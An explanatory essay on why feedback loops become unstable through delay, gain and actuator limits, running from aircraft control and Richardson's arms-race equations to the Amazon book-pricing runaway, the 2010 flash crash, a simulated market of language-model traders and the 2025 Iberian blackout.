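∫₀^∞ ln *S*(ω) dω = 0

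where ω is the frequency. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, so over all frequencies the two cancel exactly. If a loop halves every disturbance from 0 to 1 cycle a second, for example, and can act only up to 3 cycles a second, it must enlarge disturbances between 1 and 3 by an average of about 41 per cent.

The control engineer Gunter Stein made this law the subject of a 1989 lecture, "Respect the Unstable". In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the quantity that the law conserves "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but never get rid of it. Stein argues that the designer can't make the dirt negligible by spreading it over the infinite range of high frequencies, because the hardware would have to respond precisely at all of them. Real hardware can't do this because metal flexes, computers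 take readings at intervals, and motors run out of power. Nearly all the dirt therefore has to fit within the limited range of frequencies where the equipment behaves predictably, which Stein calls the available bandwidth.

If the controlled system is unstable by itself, the total is positive and equals π times the sum of the rates at which its unstable movements would grow. This explains why most people can balance a long stick on a hand but not a short one. A short stick falls faster, and people react well only up to about two movements a second. Stein calculates that balancing becomes much harder once the stick is shorter than about half a metre.

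The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. At some speeds, a small upward or downward tilt of its nose would double in just over a tenth of a second if uncorrected. The airframe started to bend at about seven cycles a second, which limited how quickly the controls could respond. Stein used little more than these facts and Bode's integral to find that the best available phase margin was about 35°, below the 45° required by the military specification. Several teams had already used sophisticated software to search for a better controller and failed. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the specification, and it completed 374 flights without an accident.

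The calculation does not depend on any particular control method. Automatic Control LTH's *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a university lecture, likewise lists time delays and unstable parts among the limits that hold regardless of the controller's design. Better software can change which disturbances the loop handles poorly and waste less of the available margin, but it still has to act on delayed information.

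### What happens at the actuator's limit

Nyquist's test and Bode's integral apply to linear systems, but every real system stops being linear when a correction gets large enough. The actuator, which is the part that carries out the correction (such as a valve or a wing flap), can move only so far and so fast.

Suppose a deviation grows by 20 per cent at every step, and the actuator can remove at most 3 units per step. A deviation of 14 grows to 16.8, the actuator reduces it to 13.8, and it keeps falling after that. A deviation of 16 grows to 19.2, and the actuator can reduce it only to 16.2, which is larger than before. The boundary is at 15, where the growth per step equals the largest possible correction. Above 15, no controller can bring the deviation back, because it grows by more than the actuator can remove. Engineers call such a system locally stable, since it returns to its target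 only after disturbances below a certain size.

A limit on an actuator's speed can also add delay. When the controller commands a movement faster than the actuator can make, the response arrives late. This extra delay affects only large, rapid commands, sometimes severely, so a loop with a comfortable phase margin in ordinary use can lose it during a violent swing. Stein simulated the X-29's controller with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. It handled small commands, though with a large overshoot. As the commands grew, the surfaces reached their top speed, and then a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge.

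A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed while landing on 2 February 1989, on one of its first test flights. Like the X-29, the Gripen was unstable without its computers, although its deviations grew only about half as fast. It had three digital control channels and three simpler backups, and early reports suggested that none of the hardware had failed. Investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations in which the control surfaces reached their limits. Backup channels protect against a broken computer, but they did not help here because the fault was in the control system's design.

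Engineers redesigned and retested the Gripen's control software, but a second aircraft crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded. According to Stein, a designer can deal with the problem by assuming from the start that the actuators are slower than they are in ordinary use. The controller then reacts more gently, so it suppresses disturbances less well. The second crash shows that this kind of fault is hard to find by testing, since an aircraft can behave well on many flights before a manoeuvre is large enough to reach the limit.

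Organisations can reach similar limits. If a headquarters' staff can read ten reports an hour and thirty arrive, unread reports pile up and they act on older and older information as the crisis grows. This is an analogy, and nobody can calculate a headquarters' phase margin as Stein did for an aircraft. But it gives a reason to doubt that a system's delay will be the same in an emergency as on a quiet day.

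### Speed and strength

Shortening the delay can stabilize a loop, but raising the gain can cancel the benefit. Frank's loop, with a gain of 5 and a delay of 0.33, is unstable. If its delay fell to 0.1, the product of gain and delay would drop from 1.65 to 0.5 and the loop would settle quickly. The designer could then raise the gain to suppress slow disturbances more strongly, which is often why people buy faster equipment. But at a gain of 16, the product would be 1.6 and the loop would be unstable again.

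Speeding up the controller but not the sensor can also make a stable loop unstable. In the table, the controller with a one-step delay is stable. Suppose a step is an hour, and someone upgrades the controller to act every half hour but keeps the old thermometer, whose reading is still an hour out of date. The reading is now two steps old. If the controller still removes 0.8 of the reported error each time, the room's temperature swings more and more widely, as in the last column of the table. The upgrade has doubled the amount of correction per hour without making the information any newer. A faster computer attached to the same radar could have the same effect, unless its designers made each response weaker.

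So a faster loop is not in itself less stable. In a loop that corrects deviations, waiting for human approval adds delay, and removing that delay can make the loop steadier. But Morărescu points out that a suitable delay can stabilise some oscillating systems. For example, a push that depends on where a frictionless pendulum was a moment ago can slow it by opposing its movement, which a push that depends only on its current position cannot do.

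Shortening the delay does not stabilize a loop that amplifies deviations too strongly. *Pantograph Difference Equations* shows that if λ and δ are both positive and add up to more than 1, no choice of delay makes the loop return to its target. Each reaction adds to the deviation, so reacting to newer information only makes the deviation grow sooner.

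## How two systems that react to each other can run away

Suppose the two opposing air-defence networks described at the start, A and B, each keep a score of their own alertness. When A detects a rise in B's score, it raises its own by 0.9 points for every point of the rise. B responds to A in the same way, but adds 0.8 points for every point. If a fault adds 10 points to B's score, A adds 9 in response, B adds 7.2, A adds about 6.5, and the additions keep shrinking until they are negligible.

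Each side reacts once per round, so a full round multiplies the latest increase by both factors, here 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This product is the pair's loop gain. If it is below 1, the reactions die out, but they can still add up to a large change. In the example, B ends up about 36 points above where it began, more than three times the original fault. If the product is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the growth continues until something limits it, such as a person who notices and steps in or a top alert level.

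Escalation can run away even when the product is only slightly above 1. If an upgrade raises A's factor to 1.35, the product becomes 1.08, and the additions double about every nine rounds. That takes nine days if staff officers review the other side's posture each morning, and nine seconds if computers do it once a second.

Because the factors multiply, restraint on one side can offset overreaction on the other. A pair with factors of 1.5 and 0.6 settles down because the product, 0.9, is less than 1. So neither side can tell from its own equipment alone whether the pair is stable.

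### Two corrections can make an amplifier

Two systems can also run away when each tries to correct the change it detects. Suppose an electrician mistakenly wires the thermostat in each of two neighbouring rooms to the other room's heater. When room 1 gets slightly cold, its thermostat turns up the heater in room 2. Room 2 then gets too warm, so its thermostat turns down the heater in room 1, which gets colder still. The cycle repeats, so room 1 keeps getting colder and room 2 keeps getting hotter, even though both thermostats are working correctly.

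Magoroh Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, gave a simple way to spot such loops, which is to count the negative links, those where a rise in one thing causes a fall in the next. A loop with an odd number of negative links counteracts deviations, and a loop with an even number amplifies them. One of his examples is a growing city. More people produce more garbage, which feeds more bacteria, which cause more disease, which reduces the population. That loop has one negative link, so it counteracts population growth. But more people also bring modernization and better sanitation, which means fewer bacteria, less disease and still more people. That loop has two negative links, which cancel, so it amplifies growth. Both loops run at once, and what happens to the city depends on which is stronger.

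Maruyama thought that cybernetics had concentrated on self-correcting systems and neglected what he called deviation-amplifying processes, including international conflicts, in which a small and perhaps accidental "initial kick" grows into a large difference. He imagined a plain where the soil is equally good everywhere. A farmer happens to settle at one spot, others join him, someone opens a tool shop, and eventually the spot becomes a city. A historian who looks for something special about that spot will not find it, because the city grew through feedback between settlers. Likewise, an investigator will not find the cause of an escalation in the size of the first incident.

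Maruyama also described how such growth can end. Capital produces profit, which produces more capital, but as profits rise, income tax takes more of them, and capital eventually levels off.

### The 23-million-dollar book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. By the next day both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million. Eisen, who recounted the episode in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), began to follow the page closely.

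Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of bordeebook, the only other seller of new copies. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by almost 27 per cent. At that rate, a price of $100 would exceed $23 million after 52 rounds.

Neither rule was faulty by itself. If a competitor charges a steady $50, the first rule gives a price a few cents lower and the second gives $63.53. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He suspected that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy and resell it, which would require a markup. Some buyers might pay extra because bordeebook had a much longer record of good customer ratings. He also pointed out that neither program checked whether its price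 made sense.

A product below 1 would not have fixed this. If bordeebook had added only 0.1 per cent, the product would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero. Each seller's rule used only the other seller's price, so nothing tied the prices to what the book had cost or what anyone would pay for it.

The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, apparently because someone had noticed, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. But when Anderson (2011) reported the story in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* on 23 April, the price was back up to $237.19. That figure does not exactly match what the old factors predict, so the rules may have changed a little, but resetting the price had not ended the climb. A reader commented under the article that he hoped the same thing would not happen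 with weapon systems or in his car.

The runaway did no harm because nobody had to buy the book, and it was slow enough for a biologist to work out both factors by hand. Two programs with the same factors, reacting once a second, would have escalated as far in less than a minute.

### Pressing back as hard as the other side

The two sellers' programs knew each other's prices exactly. People who try to match each other's actions can escalate without meaning to, because they misjudge how strong their own actions are. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), by Shergill, Bays and colleagues, tested this with six pairs of volunteers. Each person rested their left index finger in a moulded support, with a force sensor on top of the finger. A motor first pressed on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five sheets of paper. The two then took turns pressing on the sensor over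 the other's finger for three seconds. The researchers told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

The force rose in every pair, by an average of 3.2 newtons over eight turns, to about the weight of a full can of soft drink. The mean increase was 38 per cent a turn. A round has two turns, so the product of the two reactions was about 1.38 × 1.38 = 1.9, although both people were trying to keep it at 1.

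A second experiment tested twelve people individually to find out why. Each felt a force on the left index finger, then tried to reproduce it by pressing on that finger with the right one. They consistently pressed too hard, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and reduces them, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. If so, two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be honestly reporting what they felt.

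The forces were tiny and the first experiment involved only twelve people, so it does not show how real fights start. The joystick result is also evidence against applying the finding directly to modern weapons, which people mostly operate through controls. But the arithmetic applies to any bias in the same direction. Suppose each of two systems underestimates its own actions and so responds 10 per cent too strongly. Each round of two responses then multiplies the intensity by 1.21, and an exchange that both sides meant to keep level doubles in fewer than four rounds.

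### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served with the Friends Ambulance Unit in the First World War. He published them in 1919, but as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, they reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death. The arms-race model has two equations:

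d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the levels of arms in two countries, A and B, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are their rates of change. The coefficient *k* measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and *l* measures how strongly B reacts to A's. Richardson called *a* and *b* fatigue, the pressure that cost and exhaustion put on each country to cut its existing arms. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which lead a country to arm regardless of what the other side holds, or goodwill if they are negative.

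A stops changing its arms when d*x*/d*t* is zero, which happens at *x* = (*k*/*a*)*y* + *g*/*a*. So if B permanently adds one unit of arms, A eventually adds *k*/*a* units. In the same way, B eventually adds *l*/*b* units for each unit that A adds. One round of reactions therefore multiplies a disturbance by (*k*/*a*)(*l*/*b*), and this product is below 1 exactly when

*ab* > *kl*

The condition can also be derived without dividing the race into rounds. Suppose that both countries' deviations from equilibrium change in proportion to e^(λ*t*), so that a positive λ means growth. Putting this into the equations gives

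(λ + *a*)(λ + *b*) = *kl*

At λ = 0 the left side equals *ab*, and it increases with λ. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, some positive λ satisfies the equation, so the deviation grows. If *kl* is smaller than *ab*, both solutions are negative, so every deviation shrinks.

Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, with *a* = *b* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 1. If *k* = *l* = 0.4, then *ab* is 0.25 and *kl* is 0.16, so the race is stable. Both countries settle at 10 units of arms, where a reaction of 4 and a grievance of 1 balance a fatigue of 5. If *k* = *l* = 0.6, then *kl* is 0.36 and arms grow without limit. The growth rate approaches 10 per cent per unit of time, so arms double about every seven units of time.

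| Time | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 0.4 | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 536.0 |

At time 2 an observer could hardly tell the two races apart, because the grievances drive most of the early growth in both.

When two countries react strongly to each other, even goodwill does not guarantee peace. If *k* and *l* stay at 0.6 but *g* = *h* = −1, the equilibrium is again at 10, but it is now unstable, like the marble on top of the upturned bowl. If both countries start with 9 units, they disarm completely, and if they start with 11, they arm without limit. As in Maruyama's plain, a small difference at the start determines the outcome.

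### The small-gain condition, with and without delay

Control engineers use a general version of the same rule. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) developed stability conditions based on loop gain for systems that may be nonlinear or change over time. In the resulting small-gain theorem, a system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify any incoming signal. If two systems are each stable alone and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop they form is also stable.

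In Richardson's model, country A receives B's arms level as its input and produces its own arms level as its output. A magnifies a steady input by *k*/*a*. It magnifies a fluctuating input less, because its arms take time to rise and fall. Its gain is therefore *k*/*a*, and B's is *l*/*b*, so the small-gain condition is

(*k*/*a*)(*l*/*b*) < 1

which is *ab* > *kl* again. In the two races in the table, the product is 0.64 and 1.44.

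The small-gain condition guarantees stability, but a loop can be stable without meeting it. A thermostat without delay can have a loop gain of five and still be stable, because its feedback corrects deviations. In Richardson's model both countries react to more arms with more arms, so the feedback amplifies changes and a loop gain above 1 always means a runaway.

Like some of the loops described earlier, this one can be stable at any delay. If each country learns about the other's arms late but responds to its own costs at once, *ab* > *kl* is still enough for stability. A delay can considerably slow the escalation of an unstable pair, but it does not make the pair stable. In the race with *k* = *l* = 0.6, delaying each country's reaction to the other by five time units lengthens the doubling time from about 7 units to about 26.

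This changes if the restraint is late as well. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which each country reacts to both sides' arms as they stood some time ago. They prove that when *ab* > *kl*, the equilibrium is stable only if the delay is shorter than

π[(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4(*ab* − *kl*))] / 4(*ab* − *kl*)

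For the stable race in the table, this threshold is about 1.75 time units. An earlier analysis put it three times too high. The threshold follows from how the difference between the two countries' arms changes. Each country cuts its arms if it was ahead one delay earlier and adds to them if it was behind, so the difference shrinks at a rate of *a* + *k* = 0.9 times its value one delay earlier. This is a delayed correction with a gain of 0.9, so the earlier rule applies, and gain times delay must stay below π/2. If the delay is longer, the countries take turns being ahead, by larger and larger amounts.

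Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That is too strong a claim about actual countries. Governments usually know what weapons they own, although factories, contracts and parliaments can delay a decision to stop buying more. How far the result applies depends on the length of that delay, so knowing that intelligence about a rival is old is not enough to determine it.

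The rule for two countries is also not enough to show that a larger group is stable. Suppose each of three countries has a fatigue of 0.5 and reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.3. Any two of them alone would be stable, because the product of their reaction-to-fatigue ratios is 0.36, which is below 1. But when all three interact, each has a combined reaction of 0.6 against a fatigue of 0.5, and an arms race follows. This is one reason why networks of many systems need separate treatment.

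### How well the model fits real arms races

Richardson compared his equations with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. The spending had grown exponentially, which he took as support for the equations. He also knew that many wars had not followed an arms race. By his count, historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

Exponential growth is weak evidence that two countries are reacting to each other, because other processes can produce it. As Smith points out, a country's own military and arms industry could drive up its spending without any reaction to a rival, or both countries could be reacting to a third. In Maruyama's commercial example of the second possibility, an iron company and a tool company buy from each other, and the output of both rises when a ship industry develops nearby. Anyone who looked only at the two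 companies might think that each had caused the other's growth.

A more demanding test is to estimate the coefficients from yearly data and check whether each country's arms respond to the other's. Researchers have to decide what to count as arms, which exchange rate to use, how long the delays are and what else to include, and each decision can change the results. The model may therefore fail because of one of these choices, or succeed only because the researcher tried versions until one worked. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. The evidence from military spending in India and Pakistan looked more promising for 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

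One clearer case of a declared reaction rule is Britain's policy, before the First World War, of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. But one country's rule is only half of the loop, and the loop runs away only if the other countries react strongly enough.

The equations also don't include a decision to fight. Richardson suggested that a runaway arms race could lead to war, but the mathematics equally allows it to lead to bankruptcy. War, bankruptcy and treaties are all outside the model. Stability in Richardson's sense also differs from crisis stability, because a stable arms race can leave two countries with forces that make a surprise attack attractive.

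### Fixed reactions and strategic choice

Many critics reject fixed coefficients because governments consider what the other side will do when they choose their arms. Game theorists often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government is better off arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. A government in that position can bargain, bluff, build a different kind of weapon or wait for the rival to run out of money. It may react strongly to an increase one year and not react to the same increase the next, so a coefficient measured in the past may not hold in the next crisis. The ability to choose does not by itself make anyone safe, however. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed how two sides' reasoning about each other's fear can build on itself.

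The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas objected for a nearly opposite reason. He thought armament policy mostly followed internal imperatives, so it was doubtful at best that a country was reacting to its rival. Both criticisms could be right about different countries.

In 1975 the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of the same type as Richardson's from the best strategies for two sides in a nuclear war. Rational planners can therefore behave, for a time, as if they were following Richardson's equations with fixed coefficients. But the coefficients would depend on the planners' aims and weapons and would change when those did, which may be why statisticians have had trouble finding stable ones.

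Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That is a serious limitation in a theory of governments, but it suggests that automatic systems might fit the model better, since a machine does not reconsider a pre-programmed response unless someone has programmed it to. In Eisen's record, the two sellers' factors stayed the same for more than a week while the prices became absurd. Few statistical studies of arms races have found anything so regular, but one pair of pricing programs is thin evidence about weapons.

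A machine's response can follow a fixed rule without being proportional to the signal. Suppose that each of two systems answers a signal of size *s* with a response of *s*²/10. A signal of 5 brings a response of 2.5, then about 0.6, and soon almost nothing. A signal of 12 brings 14.4, then 20.7, then 43. The pair is stable for signals below 10 and runs away above that, so no single factor describes it. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) extends the small-gain condition to such systems by replacing the two numbers with functions. Roughly, the combined response after one round has to be smaller than the original signal at every size, so tests with small signals are not enough. Systems that learn from experience are even harder to assess, since their responses may change between the test and the crisis.

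The owner of a military system also knows only one of the two factors in the product, because a rival has good reasons to keep its own response secret. Testing the system against a copy of itself doesn't measure the product with the rival's system. A system with a factor of 0.9 looks safe against its copy, where the product is 0.81, but against a rival with a factor of 1.3 the product is 1.17, which is above 1.

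## What markets and power grids show about networks of automatic systems

Two systems that react to each other settle if the product of their reactions is below 1, but three can run away even when every pair would be stable alone. Stock exchanges, power grids and armed forces connect hundreds or thousands of automatic systems. Ashby had already found that adding units to a homeostat made it much less likely to settle, and in 1970 he and Mark Gardner returned to the problem with a computer. They linked 4, 7 or 10 variables at random and varied the connectance, the share of all possible links that exist. As connectance rose, the networks tended to stay stable up to a critical value and then suddenly became unstable.

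### How large a random network can be

Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, extended this result to very large networks in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). His model has *S* species, although the mathematics applies to other kinds of parts too. Each species, left alone, returns to its equilibrium at a rate of 1. A fraction *C* of the possible links exist, and the strength of each link is a random number that is as likely to be positive as negative. The typical size of these numbers, their standard deviation, is σ. As the ecologist Stefano Allesina puts the result, the network is almost surely stable if

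σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost surely unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel. In a network of 1,000 parts with a connectance of 0.1, about 100 others act on each part. If each push has a strength of 0.1 and a random direction, they typically add up to √100 × 0.1 = 1, which is just enough to overcome the part's own tendency to return. If all 100 pushed the same way, they would add up to 10.

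Many military reactions reinforce each other, because an alert on one side tends to raise alertness elsewhere. In a network where every link amplifies, the effects don't cancel out, so the network is stable only if the average link strength times the number of links per part stays below 1. The table compares the two limits at a connectance of 0.1.

| Parts | Links per part | Limit on strength, random directions | Limit on strength, all amplifying |
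|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

May's result puzzled ecologists because tropical forests and coral reefs persist despite containing huge numbers of interacting species. Part of the explanation may be that species limit their own numbers more strongly than May's condition assumes. In Jacquet (2016), the 1 in that condition becomes *d*, the strength of each species' self-limitation, so doubling *d* doubles the limit on σ.

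Real networks are also not random. Allesina and Tang (2012) found that links between predators and prey stabilize a network, while links between competitors, or between species that help each other, destabilize it. Maruyama's method of counting negative links roughly explains why. More prey feed more predators, and more predators leave fewer prey, so that pair has one negative link and corrects deviations. Two competitors have two negative links and two helpers have none, so both pairs amplify deviations. A predator-prey network can be stable at any size if the two species in each pair are linked closely enough. However, Allesina and Tang also proved that giving such a network a realistic food-web structure makes it less likely to be stable.

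Two forces that each raise their alert level when the other does are linked like species that help each other, which is one of the destabilizing patterns. Storms and droughts have already tested the combinations of species alive in a forest today, but rival weapon networks seldom interact at full strength before a crisis. Nobody has measured *S*, *C* or σ for a military network, and May's condition covers only small disturbances close to an equilibrium. The condition is a reason to distrust the claim that a large network must be safe because each part is, but it doesn't show whether a particular network is unsafe.

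### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a similar concern, without equations, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He classified technologies by two properties. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack, so that one step follows another quickly and operators can't easily pause it or substitute something else. It is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see at the time. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but leaves people time to fix a mistake in one department. A nuclear power station is both tightly coupled and complex. Perrow argued that a serious accident in such a system is "normal", meaning that it will happen sooner or later however careful everyone is.

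Perrow's argument rests partly on a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise when something strange happens, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires strict rules set in advance. He doubted that one organization could do both. He also said that safety devices can cause accidents, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

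Researchers at Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, answered that some organizations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents are rare and crews follow strict routines but let whoever knows most take over in an emergency. Perrow's categories are also matters of judgement, and almost any system looks complex after an accident. The categories are most useful for asking where a system has slack and who can see what is going on. The American stock market had little slack one afternoon in May 2010, and nobody could see what was happening in it.

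### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell about 9 per cent on 6 May 2010 and recovered within the hour. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It begins with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

Traders were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

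Setting the pace of selling by volume is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original seller, these firms and others together pushed the price down about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. Under the 9 per cent rule, the original seller would respond to that volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts, even though the firms had absorbed only about 200.

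The fall spread to ordinary shares through another automatic reaction. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which pushed share prices down.

At 2:45:28 the E-Mini fell 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), the head of the futures exchange CME, told the Senate that only 1,100 contracts had changed hands in that fall. The fall triggered a device in the exchange's computers that stops trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise. The investor's program, the original disturbance, kept selling until about 2:51, well into the recovery, but other traders now reacted to it differently.

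The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how safety thresholds in trading firms' own systems led them to hold back from trading. A firm that stops trading when prices look wrong protects itself, but it also removes a buyer. With so few real orders left, some shares traded for less than a penny and others for $100,000. Unlike the futures exchange's pause, which had stopped buyers and sellers together, the firms' separate pauses mostly left sellers with almost no buyers.

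High-frequency traders got much of the public blame. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared their trading in the E-Mini on 6 May with their trading on the three days before. It concluded that they did not cause the crash, and that they traded during it much as they had on the earlier days. Behaviour that had passed unnoticed the day before became part of a runaway because the market around it had changed. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, an inspector might have found no malfunctioning program.

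People still disagree about what started the crash. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of helping to cause it by placing huge sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but their effect on 6 May is disputed. Either way, one seller's orders were a small part of the day's trading, and the size of the fall came from the reactions to them.

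### Language models in a simulated crash

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, asked what would happen if language models made the decisions. They described a position of 300 shares to three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash), along with recent prices and sometimes a headline, and recorded how often each model bought, sold or held. They then simulated a market of hundreds of traders who made these choices with the same probabilities.

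The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. Other traders know the true value and buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below it. A large seller then sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price falls until the buying matches the selling, at about 733/80 = $9.2 below the true value. This fall of 9.2 per cent is similar in size to the crash of 2010.

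With 400 DeepSeek traders in the market, the same sale lowered the price by 17.3 per cent. DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its position was losing money, so the first fall set off more selling, which lowered the price further. With 800 such traders the fall reached 23.7 per cent. Gemini did some buying as the price fell, and 400 Gemini traders deepened the crash only to 10.8 per cent. Luna never sold on price changes alone, so the crash stayed at 9.2 per cent. The danger here came from selling at a loss after a large fall, which not every language model tends to do.

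Each simulated trader made a decision every four minutes, because Wang and Saxena had measured a four-minute delay in a popular trading program. When the DeepSeek traders decided every minute instead, the crash deepened to 35.9 per cent. Rough arithmetic explains most of the difference. If 400 traders each sell 300 shares within four minutes, they add 500 shares a second to the original 733, and the price has to fall by about 15 per cent for the buyers to absorb them all. If they sell within one minute, they add 2,000 a second, and the price has to fall by about 34 per cent. The traders sell no more shares than before, but they sell them faster than the correcting buyers can take them, because those buyers, like an aircraft's control surfaces, can respond only so fast.

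Varying the traders made the crash smaller but did not prevent it. The crash reached 13.3 per cent when each trader had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes, and 12.8 per cent when the three models were mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a related theoretical argument that if many agents run on one shared model, a flaw in the model affects all of them together, and adding more agents does not reduce its effect. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative.

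A safety rule that stopped each trader from trading after a 3 per cent loss brought the crash back to 9.2 per cent. Surprisingly, a stop-loss, which automatically sells a trader's position after the same loss, made crashes worse. Across the experiments, it turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half, because each wave of forced sales pushed other traders past their own limits.

These figures describe a toy market. Its buyers always know the true value, never run out of money and are never too afraid to buy, which makes it steadier than a real market. On the other hand, its DeepSeek traders all follow one policy and sell everything in a single order. That policy was estimated from only nine answers for each market situation. Resampling those answers moved the 17.3 per cent figure to between 15.8 and 18.1, so the sampling error is modest, but resampling doesn't test whether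 real investors would use such agents in this way. A separate check in which Luna made live decisions agreed with the simulation, but it covered only the response to a false headline. The order of magnitude may not carry over to a real exchange, but the effect of speed probably does, since it depends only on traders selling faster than buyers buy.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

Fifteen years after the flash crash, a similar chain of protective reactions caused a power grid to fail. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, leaving more than 50 million people without power, in some places for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), it was Europe's most severe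 blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage rising too high.

Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing lasting work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long transmission lines supply it when they carry little load, so high voltage tends to be a problem when demand is low. Generators can absorb the excess, but each has a protective switch that disconnects it if the voltage gets high enough to cause damage.

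Those two facts make an amplifying loop. If one generator disconnects, the grid loses the reactive power it was absorbing, so the voltage rises and may reach the limit at which the next one disconnects. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides with which the panel presented its findings, lists three large losses in south-west Spain:

| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
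| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

The second of the three came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about one second later. By 12:33:19 the two countries' grids were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the loss of the last link to France at 12:33:24, less than half a minute after the first event.

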